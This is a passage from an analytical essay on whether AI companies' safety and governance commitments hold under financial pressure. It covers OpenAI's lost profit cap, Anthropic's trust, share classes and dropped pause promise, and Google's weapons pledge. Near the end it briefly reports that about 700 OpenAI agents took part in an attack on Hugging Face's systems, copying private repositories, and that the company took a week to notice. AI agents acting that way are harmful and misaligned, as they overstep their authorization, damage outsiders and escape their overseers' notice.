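Bonta brought the case under California's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, which apply to companies whether or not a charity controls them. The state seeks court orders, any profits from the alleged violations, and penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. For a company of OpenAI's size, an order to change how it tests models could matter far more than the penalties. But a judge could decide the case without ruling on whether the Foundation's directors fulfilled their duty to the mission, so court enforcement of the 2025 agreement is still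 untested.

The same agreement requires the company to report publicly on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. The first report was due around the end of October 2026, but none is known to have appeared by early December. Not For Private Gain had asked the company to use the report to explain when the committee had intervened, what staff the committee had and what it knew before the July incident. A late report would be a small breach compared with the loss of the cap, but publishing one is among the few commitments that the public can check without private documents.

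OpenAI is also preparing to sell shares to the public. It filed confidential listing papers in June 2026 and said it had not decided on the timing, according to *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026). Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's special shares and the committee's contract would remain in place after a listing.

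Shareholders have a limited way to resist the OpenAI Foundation. They can remove company directors by a two-thirds vote, though shareholders other than the Foundation may not remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If each share carries one vote and the Foundation votes its 26% against a removal, the removal would need about 90% of the remaining votes. If new share sales reduced the Foundation's holding to 15%, about 78% would be enough. The Foundation would still choose the replacements, but directors would know that investors could dismiss them for putting the mission first.

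## Anthropic: a trust, a safety policy and a stock-market listing

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, sold shares to the public in November 2026, while OpenAI was still preparing to do so. Former OpenAI staff founded the company in 2021. It has never had a charity as its parent, so Delaware and California cannot use charity law to influence it as they did when negotiating OpenAI's restructuring. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation whose stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

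Anthropic made two commitments meant to keep it to this purpose. It set up a trust with the power to elect most of its directors, and it promised to pause if its safety measures fell behind its models. The company's charter protects the trust's power, and the trust is still in place. The promise to pause was part of a policy that the board could rewrite, and the board did so in February 2026.

### The trust and its special share

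Shareholders normally elect a company's directors, can remove them and are the only people who can sue them. In its 2023 announcement of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, Anthropic argued that these rules push directors to put shareholders' financial interests first. Becoming a public benefit corporation had not changed who could hold the directors to account. Anthropic expected AI to cause very large harms to people who had no contract with the company, so it created the trust as a new kind of shareholder to represent them.

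The trust holds Class T stock, which carries no right to profits but lets the trustees elect and remove some of the directors. The number of directors they could elect was to rise with time and fundraising and reach a majority within four years. Anthropic wanted simple governance while it was small and stronger checks once its decisions affected more people.

The trust has five seats. Anthropic's board chose the first trustees, and the trustees now choose their own successors, much as Mozilla's board does. Trustees cannot have a financial interest in the company. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), they decide by majority vote, give notice to a committee of Anthropic's board, and serve one-year terms, renewable without limit.

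The trustees have much less direct power than OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a model's release. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that Anthropic's listing documents deny the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy, although *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company* (Tangermann, 2026) described the trust as able to delay or stop a release too. The trustees exert influence by advising and choosing directors. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, cited this limit on their power when he told The Verge that he did not have "strong hopes" for the trust once Anthropic went public.

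### How the trust used its power

The trust appointed Jay Kreps, a software executive, to the board in 2024 and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in 2025. Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft, joined in February 2026. In April the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. His appointment gave the trust's appointees four of the seven seats, about a year before the deadline Anthropic had set in 2023.

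The majority lasted only weeks, because Kreps resigned in May. The trust had not replaced him by 7 October, when *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous account of the company's charter, urged the trustees to fill the seat. While the seat was empty, the trust's appointees held only three of the six occupied seats.

Of the trust's five original trustees, only the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health charity, was still serving in October 2026. Paul Christiano, who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September, had left Anthropic's trust in 2024 for a government post. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the other trustees as Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and the Harvard physicist Christopher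 Stubbs. One seat was vacant.

The trustees are experienced and independent, but unlike Christiano, none made a career in AI safety research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the trust looked like a good governance body and "not an AI safety body". The trustees can hire or consult specialists, but they will find it harder to challenge Anthropic's managers on a technical question if they depend on others to explain it.

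### The founders' share

In 2026 Anthropic gave its seven founders a special share of their own. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported in August that the aim was to protect them from outside shareholder pressure. Such arrangements are common. Lichtenberg notes that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock.

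Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document it filed on 26 October, describes five classes.

| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on | Share of profits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | General matters, with 49.9% of the vote between them | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
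| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the vote | No |
| T (one share) | The trust | Electing and removing a majority of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The general vote elects three of the seven directors, and the trust elects the other four. But according to Zinner, one of those four needs further approval, so the trustees can fill only three seats on their own.

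A majority of the founders must agree on how to use the Class F share. If they cannot, its votes are split in proportion to the Class A votes, which leaves the decision to the other voting shareholders and to the founders voting their own Class A stock. The share lapses once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. The trust's share has no expiry date, so Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic after enough founders have left.

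Until then, the founders have more influence than the trust over most shareholder decisions, and unlike the trustees they have a large financial interest. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price. They have pledged to give away 80% of their holdings, which would still leave each with about $4 billion. Ann Lipton, a law professor at the University of Colorado, told The Verge that the founders and the trust together hold the real power over Anthropic, and that "you either trust" them to balance society's interests "or you don't" (quoted by Tangermann).

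### Who can override the trust

In 2023, Anthropic described the trust as an experiment and wanted to be able to correct mistakes in its design. It expected the trustees and either the board or the other shareholders to agree to most changes. But it also included "failsafe" provisions that would let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority would rise as the trust gained power, but the announcement gave no percentages.

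Anthropic's supermajority rule lets shareholders bypass the body that is supposed to restrain them, unlike Debian's 3:1 rule, which protects a founding text from the people who vote on it. A paper discussed by Fortune (2026) nevertheless judged Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's.

For a long time outsiders could not check these rules. The charter, which loops examined in early October, had no provision for shareholders to override the trust, and it allowed the trust's share to be converted into ordinary stock only with the trust's consent. The override therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. loops argued that a company whose purpose is to benefit the public should publish the documents that determine who controls it.

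After reading the S-1, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which implies that the founders' 50.1% is not enough alone. The new structure also makes an override by outside investors much less likely, because they cannot reach even a simple majority against united founders on any matter decided by the general vote.

### A dispute over a release

Suppose Anthropic finishes a model and its directors disagree about when to release it. The four elected by the trust want to hold it back for six months while staff improve its safeguards. The other three want to release it immediately. The board votes four to three for the delay.

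The founders could outvote all other shareholders combined in a general vote, but that vote fills only the three board seats they already control, and shareholders cannot normally order a board to release a product. To get a product released, the founders would have to win over one of the trust's directors, persuade the trustees to replace one, or get employees to join them in overriding the trust. Public shareholders who wanted the revenue could not change the result by voting.

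The employees' choice would be hard to predict. Many own stock that could lose value if a rival released a similar model first, but many joined because of the company's stated concern for safety. At OpenAI in 2023, staff reversed a board's decision by threatening to leave. Anthropic's employees could make the same threat, and would also have a formal vote.

If one of the trust's seats were vacant, as one was for much of 2026, the same disagreement would produce a three-to-three tie. According to loops, the charter in force before the listing let the chief executive break ties if he was a director and had no conflict of interest. Dario Amodei could then have released the model without anyone overriding the trust, so a vacant seat can weaken the trust as much as a hostile vote can.

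The trust's directors might also agree with management when the trustees do not. The trustees could replace those directors, but only if the trustees knew enough about the model to object in time. Anthropic must notify the trust before certain major actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The examples loops gives do not include an ordinary release.

The trust's power to elect directors has worked as designed, but it is untested as a safeguard against a decision the founders want. Nobody is known to have tried to override the trust, and its directors are not known to have outvoted the founders on a safety question.

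### The promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set out AI Safety Levels, modelled on the biosafety levels used in laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Each level described dangerous capabilities and the safeguards a model with those capabilities would need. Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if it could build more capable models before it had the matching safeguards.

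The promise gave Anthropic a commercial reason to work on safety, because it would have to finish the safeguards before it could continue. Anthropic also hoped that competitors would adopt similar policies and that governments would later turn them into law. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published comparable frameworks with different terms.

In May 2025 Anthropic applied the policy's third level of safeguards to a new model, Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model would help someone make biological or chemical weapons. But shortly before the release, Anthropic had narrowed the security standard for that level so that it no longer covered attacks by sophisticated insiders.

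Anthropic had also widened the exceptions to the promise. The 2023 policy allowed it to loosen the restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as reckless scaling by a clearly bad actor, and in consultation with governments. A revision in October 2024 allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous level without equivalent protection, on the grounds that Anthropic would then add little to the total risk. It would have to acknowledge the danger publicly and press the US government to regulate.

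### What replaced it

Version 3.0, published in February 2026, removed the general commitment to pause. It separated what Anthropic would do by itself from what the company thought the whole industry should do, and moved many of the stricter safeguards into the second category. Anthropic kept a narrower promise to delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

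Anthropic said it would replace the old commitment with two kinds of published document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets safety goals that the company can miss without having to stop. Risk Reports, due every three to six months, explain what its models can do, what could go wrong and how well its safeguards work. In some circumstances, outside experts with access to most or all of the unpublished material must review these reports.

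Anthropic mainly argued that a pause by one company would not make the world safer if others continued. The least careful developers would then set the pace, and Anthropic could no longer do research on the most advanced models. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told TIME that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for Anthropic to stop training models. The company added that governments had not passed the rules it had hoped for, and that tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. It also doubted that any company could meet the security requirements at the highest levels without government help.

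Critics called this a broken promise, with good reason. The commitment was valuable because it would apply when stopping was expensive. Anthropic knew in 2023 that its competitors might not stop, and it wrote an exception for that situation but limited it to emergencies. People who joined the company or defended it to lawmakers because of the promise could not have known that ordinary competition would be enough to end it.

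The best defence of the change is that the old policy gave a company under pressure a reason to interpret unclear test results as a pass, because crossing a threshold meant stopping. A regular report on the overall risk gives it less reason to do that, and an outside reviewer can challenge the company's reasoning. Chris Painter of the evaluator METR welcomed the greater emphasis on reporting, but warned that without fixed thresholds, danger could rise gradually and never set off an alarm.

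Outsiders now have more information about Anthropic's risks but less assurance about what it will do when the risks are high. A bad finding could require the company to stop under the old policy, whereas managers usually decide how to respond under the new one.

The removal of the pause commitment fits the definition of erosion used here. Anthropic published the commitment, then came to depend on billions of dollars from investors, and pausing while competitors continued would have put that funding at risk. This does not show that money was the motive. The company's stated reasons may be sincere, but they are also the reasons one would expect from a company that could no longer keep its promise without risking its funding. The public commitment failed as a safeguard, as Redis's did in 2024.

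Anthropic's board approved the change. The policy required the board to consult the trust first, but did not require the trustees to agree. At the time, the trust's appointees appear to have held three of the six occupied board seats. No appointee or trustee is known to have objected publicly. They may have been persuaded by Anthropic's reasons. If so, the trust did not protect the company's best-known safety promise, because its trustees and appointees did not think the promise worth keeping.

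Version 3.1, published in April, made clear that Anthropic was still free to pause whenever it thought appropriate. Every company has that freedom, so this clarification did not restore the commitment.

### The threshold for AI-accelerated research

The revised policy includes a threshold for the point at which AI greatly speeds up AI research. Models might then improve faster than people can check them. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors in an amendment to its S-1 that it had met this threshold. It said it had based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

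Five days earlier, METR had published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Using internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought AI's help with the research was probably the main cause of the speedup. In a separate review, METR found that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

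This supports the case for outside review, since METR saw evidence that the public could not see and corrected the company's account. Within a week, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, though METR's work may not have been the reason. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement for much of the finding.

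Unlike the 2023 policy, the current one imposes no general duty to pause when a threshold is met, even if the safeguards are inadequate. The announcement did not settle whether the safeguards are adequate.

### What investors were told

Anthropic (2026) set the price at $83 a share on 18 November, trading began on the Nasdaq the next day, and the company completed the sale on 20 November. The initial offering raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). With extra shares and a private sale to seven technology companies, Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion after costs.

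Anthropic warned buyers of Class A shares in its filing that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of shareholder votes, as Lichtenberg quotes it. The filing also set out the directors' duty to weigh the company's public purpose. Buyers would therefore find it hard to claim surprise if Anthropic later gave up revenue for safety.

The filing was less clear about how much profit Anthropic would give up. Mowshowitz thought it played down both the danger from AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He also pointed to two statements that fit the reasoning behind version 3.0. Anthropic said it would let outside evaluators work inside the company, but would take the other steps in a plan called "Pacing the Frontier" only if the rest of the industry joined in. It also said it expected to lose to its competitors unless it succeeded in using AI to improve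 AI, the activity covered by the threshold it had just met.

Experts interviewed by Ortutay (2026) in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* said the company had wide latitude in deciding how to measure its benefit to society. One of them, the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis, used Twitter to illustrate how being a public benefit corporation can still matter. Twitter's directors had little choice but to accept Elon Musk's high offer in 2022, even if they thought him unsuitable, because refusing would have breached their duty to shareholders. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed the public's interest in who ran the site.

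Anthropic has also put about 5% of its stock, worth some $70 billion at the offer price, into a fund for public benefit. The fund could do a lot of good, but its Class N shares carry no general vote, so it cannot restrain Anthropic the way the OpenAI Foundation could restrain OpenAI with its special shares.

Anthropic's spending commitments will add to shareholders' pressure for revenue. The company has roughly $900 billion in long-term commitments, nearly all for computing, and about $70.7 billion falls due within a year, according to Zinner. Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that the contracts let Google tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. Google bought $10 billion of stock in the private sale, which reduced the financing still available under its agreement to $10 billion. Google and Amazon each own more than 13%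 of the company but have no general vote. Mozilla's experience suggests that a payer can influence decisions without one. Zinner cautions that no supplier is known to have used its contractual rights to pressure Anthropic.

These obligations make a long pause more expensive than it was in 2023, although the money raised leaves Anthropic better able to withstand a short one. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, Sharma (2026) urged investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would remain in place after a missed revenue target.

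The listing strengthened one safeguard, shareholders' ability to sue over the company's public purpose. Under Delaware law, shareholders of a private public benefit corporation need at least 2% of its shares to bring such a suit. At Anthropic's offer price, that would be about $28 billion of stock. At a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough, or about 24,000 Anthropic shares. A group of people worried about safety could afford that. They would still face a difficult case, because the law protects directors who made an informed decision without a personal financial interest, unless no reasonable person could have approved the decision.

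## Which safeguards held, and how far the comparison reaches AI companies

Anthropic's listing gave its smaller shareholders a right to sue, which nobody is yet known to have used. Several other safeguards at the organisations described so far are also untested, but someone has actually tried to override each of the others. The table lists the main safeguards. An enforcer counts as "outside" if it is independent of the party the commitment binds.

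| Safeguard | Who could amend it | Who outside could enforce it | Test | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mozilla's promise never to sell data | Mozilla's managers | Nobody | Advertising income put it in legal doubt (2025) | Failed |
| Redis's promise to keep the BSD licence | The company | Nobody | Competition from cloud providers (2024) | Failed |
| Open licences on released Redis and Terraform code | Nobody | Users, in court | Both companies restricted later versions (2023–24) | Held |
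| Foundation control of the NATS domain and code | CNCF | CNCF, against Synadia | Synadia demanded both (2025) | Held |
| Foundation ownership of the WordPress name | The Foundation's board | California's attorney general | Permanent licence to Automattic (2010), royalty demand (2024) | Failed |
| Debian's 3:1 rule | Developers, by a 3:1 vote | Nobody | No funder has sought a change | Untested |
| The Python Software Foundation's mission statement | The Foundation | Nobody in practice | A grant with a conflicting condition (2025) | Held |
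| Bitcoin users' power to refuse new rules | Nobody | Every user | SegWit2x (2017), BIP-110 (2026) | Held twice |
| Ethereum's promise not to interfere with programs | Most users, by installing new software | Nobody | The theft from The DAO (2016) | Failed |
| The Ethereum Foundation's Mandate | Its board | The Swiss supervisor, within limits | None yet | Untested |
| Zcash's promise to give miners all new coins after four years | Users, after a community poll | Nobody | The developers' need for income (2020) | Failed |
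| Charity law at Bootstrap, which owned Zcash's main developer | Legislators | Attorneys general and the tax authority | Insiders' offer for the wallet (2025–26) | Bent |
| Arbitrum's token vote | Token holders | Token holders, against the Foundation | The Foundation took tokens before asking (2023) | Bent |
| The fee limit in Uniswap's code | Nobody | Nobody needs to | Holders turned on a fee within the limit (2025) | Untested |
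| The OpenAI charity's control of the company | The charity's directors | Attorneys general | The dismissal of Sam Altman (2023) | Failed |
| OpenAI's profit cap | OpenAI, unless attorneys general objected | Attorneys general | Investors wanted ordinary shares (2025) | Failed |
| State officials' power over OpenAI's charity | Legislators | The officials themselves | The plan to end nonprofit control (2024–25) | Bent |
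| Anthropic's promise to pause | Its board | Nobody | Rivals kept building (2026) | Failed |
| Anthropic's trust | A large majority of stockholders | Some long-term stockholders | None yet | Untested |

### What the results have in common

A commitment might last because the party it binds cannot change it alone, because an outsider can enforce it, because users can leave and take the asset with them, or because the money comes from more than one source. The twelve safeguards that clearly held or failed give each explanation some support, but no explanation fits all twelve.

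Organizations that could drop or give away what they had promised without anyone's consent usually did so, including Mozilla, Redis, Anthropic and the WordPress Foundation. Only the Python Software Foundation had the same freedom and kept its commitment. Requiring someone else's consent did not reliably protect promises either. Of the seven promises with that safeguard, three held and four failed. Most Ethereum users went along with the rescue of The DAO's investors, Zcash's community wanted its developers paid, and two attorneys general accepted the end of OpenAI's profit cap. The safeguard worked better when the people whose consent was needed expected to lose by giving it, as CNCF did in the NATS case.

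The lack of an outside enforcer predicts failure somewhat better. Of the six commitments that no outsider could enforce, five failed, and Python's was again the exception. Of the six that an outsider could enforce, three held and three failed, because the right to enforce is useless unless its holder acts. California's attorney general is not known to have acted over the WordPress name but did intervene at OpenAI. Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and Its Charitable Purpose* describes a letter asking the two attorneys general, who could sue, to stop the restructuring. The more than 30 signatories, including Nobel laureates and former employees, appealed to these officials because they could not easily sue on their own.

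Users' freedom to leave did not stop Redis from changing its licence, but it let them move to Valkey afterwards. Bitcoin's users had more power because a coin is worth little unless other people accept it, so their refusal could stop the change. Ethereum does not fit this explanation well, because the majority broke the promise in the 2016 rescue even though opponents refused to go along and kept the original chain.

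Having several funders helped less than one might expect. The idea that it protects a mission fits Mozilla, which depended on Google, and CNCF, which had more than 800 members and could fight one of them, but not Redis, OpenAI or Anthropic, which all had several investors. Ten investors who want the same return can put as much pressure on a company as one large customer, so the variety of the funders' interests probably matters more than their number.

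The explanation that best fits these cases is that a promise lasts when someone who would be harmed by breaking it also controls something the other side needs. CNCF controlled the NATS website, and Bitcoin's users controlled whether anyone would accept the new coins. Python still fits poorly, since its board simply refused the money, perhaps partly because of the legal risk. A rule like this is easy to find after seeing the results, so it needs to be tested on other cases, such as Ben & Jerry's and Google.

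### How departing staff can defeat a guardian

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people can respond to an organisation's decline by leaving, which he called exit, or by staying and complaining, which he called voice. A believable threat to leave makes a complaint harder to ignore. But if the people who care most leave early, the organisation loses its most active critics.

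Both effects appeared at OpenAI. When the charity's directors dismissed Altman in 2023, they had the legal power to do so and owed their duty to the mission, not to investors. Fried and Reiter (2026) recount in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the directors it could not be their duty to let the company die. One director replied that the company's destruction could be consistent with the mission.

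The director may have been right about the law, but the staff's joint threat to leave for Microsoft proved stronger. The signers included Ilya Sutskever, one of the directors who had removed Altman, and Mira Murati, whom the board had just made interim chief executive. The Zcash staff didn't need a rich competitor to hire them because they could copy the wallet's open code and start their own firm.

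The threat of exit can work for or against a mission. Debian's volunteers did less work when they thought Dunc-Tank threatened the project's principles, while OpenAI's staff threatened to leave and brought back a chief executive whom the mission's guardians no longer trusted. Sutskever and Murati, whom press reports described as among OpenAI's more safety-minded people, later left and started competing companies. Because there was no mass walkout, OpenAI could carry on without them, and it lost two people who might have objected to later decisions.

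A guardian who plans to use its strongest power therefore needs the support of enough staff to keep the company running afterwards.

### Ben & Jerry's and the case against guardians

Critics of mission guardians usually expect them to do too little, because investors, founders and staff with shares all push against them. Fried and Reiter, two Harvard legal scholars, argue that guardians may also do too much, because investors cannot replace them and nobody can design a pay scheme that rewards them for benefiting humanity. Guardians may therefore harm investors and also set back their own mission, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble".

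The main example is the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. The consumer-goods company Unilever bought it in 2000 and agreed to an 11-seat board on which nine independent directors would choose their own successors. The board would protect the brand and social mission, while Unilever would appoint the chief executive and control finance and operations.

The two sides kept their quarrels private for about twenty years. In July 2021 the independent directors decided not to renew the licence of the company's Israeli producer because they objected to sales in the occupied West Bank. At least six US states then ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and Unilever's market value soon fell by almost $10 billion. In June 2022 Unilever gave the producer permanent rights to sell the ice cream under its Hebrew and Arabic names, so the sales the directors had tried to stop could continue.

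Unilever moved its ice-cream brands into a separate company in 2025. The new owner imposed a nine-year term limit that disqualified three of the independent directors, including the chair. The others resigned rather than sign its code of conduct. The former directors are challenging these changes in court.

Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI, where the board endangered investors and then lost to Altman. They consider Anthropic safer for investors because a large enough majority of stockholders can remove its guardians, and they recommend this "kill switch" to any company that wants guardians at all. They acknowledge that the switch also makes guardians less able to protect the public.

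The argument rests on three companies, only two of which had a crisis. Fried and Reiter leave out Mozilla because it has no outside investors, and the chocolate maker Hershey and the drug company Novo Nordisk because their controlling owners need profits to fund a school and research, respectively. These exclusions are sensible, but they limit the sample to companies with a severe built-in conflict. Eldar and Ørberg (2025), in *Response*, discuss an empirical study of the wider group of foundation-owned firms and note that even Novo Nordisk has had recent turmoil.

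Other causes may explain part of the harm, since Unilever published disappointing results at about the same time as the Israel announcement. Gioino (2026), in *Harvard Law*, gives a larger loss of $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months, but a longer period leaves more room for other causes. Fried also disclosed having served as an expert witness in a private arbitration related to one of the disputes the paper covers.

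It is also unclear whether the ice-cream directors had too much power or too little. *Social Mission Impossible* (2024) blames the law for exposing such subsidiaries to an unchecked parent company. On this view, a board that Unilever could not override would have got its way. The directors did win something by suing. In a settlement, Unilever promised $5 million for human-rights and humanitarian groups, and it later agreed to pay Palestinian almond farmers $2 million a year for at least ten years. Fried and Reiter treat such payments as a cost to Unilever, but the directors may have counted them as progress. The directors and Unilever soon disagreed, however, over whether Unilever had kept its word.

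Ben & Jerry's fits the rule the table suggests fairly well. The guardians cared about the promise, but Unilever controlled the staff, the money and the chief executive. Their main power was the right to sue, which won them money but did not stop the sales.

The rule also helps explain why Anthropic's guardians, who can choose directors but cannot veto a release, have less power than OpenAI's. Fried and Reiter wrote before the founders' special share made the kill switch harder for outside investors to use. Fried told Gioino that Anthropic's arrangement was untested, and that others might copy it if it worked for 10 or 15 years.

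### Google's pledge on weapons

Google's safeguard was a published promise, with no guardian to enforce it. In 2018 the company was helping the US military use AI to analyse drone footage under Project Maven. Thousands of employees signed a petition against the work and dozens resigned (Kelleher, 2018, *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*). Google decided not to renew the contract and published its *AI Principles*, which listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons.

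The employees' protest worked, but there was no one to enforce the promise they won. CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* reported that chief executive Sundar Pichai did not specify how Google would be held accountable for keeping it.

Google removed its pledge in February 2025, as Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) reported. In *Responsible AI*, Google wrote that democracies should lead a global competition in AI and that companies and governments should work together to build AI that "supports national security". Google replaced the prohibition with its own judgement, though it still promised to respect widely accepted principles of international law and to weigh benefits against risks.

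In 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI for classified work. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) reported that on 1 May the Pentagon named eight companies with such agreements. According to *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of BBC interviews, Google's contract lets the Pentagon use the models for any lawful government purpose, but not for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. The 2018 pledge had no such exception for weapons under human control.

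Some employees objected again. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, lobbied senior managers against the deal. Turner writes in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that they insisted Google would not give in, and that it then signed quietly. A director at Google left in June (Collins, 2026, *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’*), and the engineer Sofia Liguori resigned in October (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). Google replied that it reviews public-sector contracts under its AI principles and protects employees from retaliation when they raise concerns.

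These resignations are not known to have changed the contract. Competition for military work may have made Google less willing to yield than in 2018. Resigning may also have become a weaker threat, because Google's competitors OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon had signed similar contracts. It may even have silenced some critics. Liguori told the BBC that, in principle, she could not criticise Google for the rest of her life.

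Google's removal of the pledge does not clearly count as erosion as defined here, since its main income is from advertising and it did not depend on military contracts. But this makes the case more informative about amendment and enforcement, because a rich company with many customers still dropped a promise that it could change alone and that nobody outside could enforce.

### The argument from foundations to AI companies

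The case for expecting AI developers' safety commitments to weaken has four premises:

1. Many software and cryptocurrency organisations came to need money that their founding promises would have cost them.
2. When that happened, promises that an organisation could change alone, or that no outsider could enforce, usually failed.
3. AI companies' main safety commitments are promises of this kind.
4. Nothing about AI companies removes the pressure or supplies the missing safeguard.

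The cases support the first premise well. Only a few disputes support the second, and those became well known partly because someone broke a promise.

The third premise is true of the companies' voluntary policies on when a model is safe to train or release, but not of all their safeguards. OpenAI cannot unilaterally end its agreement with California. Anthropic's managers also cannot satisfy one provision of its current policy by themselves. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that both the board and the trust must approve a risk report if the company justifies going ahead partly by comparing its own contribution to the risk with what others are already doing. This is a check on the argument that rivals would build the model anyway, though the trustees would have to be willing to refuse.

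The fourth premise is the most doubtful, because AI companies differ from the earlier organisations in ways that matter.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Users cannot fork a closed AI model. A customer who dislikes Anthropic's new policy can switch to another company but cannot take Claude along, whereas Redis's users could keep the code. Closed models therefore lack this safeguard, though forking would not have helped much with safety. Valkey, a fork of Redis, restored an open licence because anyone with the code could offer it on open terms. A fork could not restore a promise to pause, because that promise requires restraint and a fork would put a second copy of a dangerous model under someone else's control.

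AI companies also need far more capital. The Python Software Foundation turned down $1.5 million, while Anthropic has roughly $900 billion in long-term spending commitments. If keeping a promise causes a delay that costs a company revenue it needs for those commitments, the pressure to break the promise is greater than in any of the earlier cases. The comparison with foundations is therefore probably too optimistic on this point.

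Rivals' conduct also matters more for AI. Debian's promise of free software benefits its users whatever its rivals do, but if Anthropic pauses and its competitors continue, the world may be no safer. Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, accept this. They considered three options for Anthropic if it could not finish its safeguards in time: pause and fall behind, use the old policy's exception and play down the added risk, or drop the promise openly and explain why. They preferred the last, partly because they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause.

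If they are right, dropping the promise may have served Anthropic's mission better than keeping it, and the earlier cases offer little guidance on that choice. But a company can almost always point to a less careful competitor, so a promise that lapses whenever one exists will seldom restrain it. The argument explains the change but doesn't make future promises more reliable. Fried and Reiter similarly conclude that having guardians at one or two companies will bring little public benefit if others take up the projects the first companies abandon.

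Williams and Freund also pointed out that Anthropic's reasoning implies it should push harder for regulation. If only collective action can solve the problem, a company that gives up acting alone has more reason to campaign for rules that bind everyone.

An AI company that breaks a safety promise can harm people who have no relationship with it. Redis's users noticed the new licence at once and had the skills to respond. Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI tested its models before about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in an attack on its systems in July 2026. According to Not For Private Gain, the agents copied several private code repositories, and OpenAI took a week to realise that its models were responsible. Outsiders cannot put pressure on a company by threatening to leave, as users can. But governments have more reason to protect outsiders from such harm than to preserve a database's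 licence, so public enforcement is more likely for AI than it was for open-source software.

### A law that enforces companies' own promises

California's SB 53 supplies some of the outside enforcement that most of the failed promises in the table lacked. It requires the largest AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

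Under SB 53, a developer can weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons. The law would therefore have helped against a company that quietly ignored its promise, but it might not have stopped Anthropic, which announced its change and explained it at length.

Companies can also choose which promises to make enforceable. Anthropic, like OpenAI, has written a separate document for its legal duties. Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI's voluntary policy makes an internal safety group responsible for deciding whether a model has crossed a danger threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. The enforceable version leaves out this responsibility. The law may therefore make published commitments more reliable but less demanding.

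Although Anthropic's promise to pause failed, voluntary promises helped to produce legislation. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that adopted safety frameworks after Anthropic published the first one in 2023. These frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, which made publishing one compulsory in California, and for laws in New York and the European Union.

### What three broken promises can show

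OpenAI dropped its profit cap, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and Google dropped its pledge on weapons. These three cases are not enough to show that AI companies' promises nearly always fail under pressure.

Suppose every such promise has the same unknown chance *p* of failing when keeping it becomes expensive, and that before looking at any cases, every value of *p* from 0 to 1 seems equally likely (a uniform prior). After *k* failures in *n* cases, the estimate of *p* is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Three failures in three cases give 4/5, or 80%.

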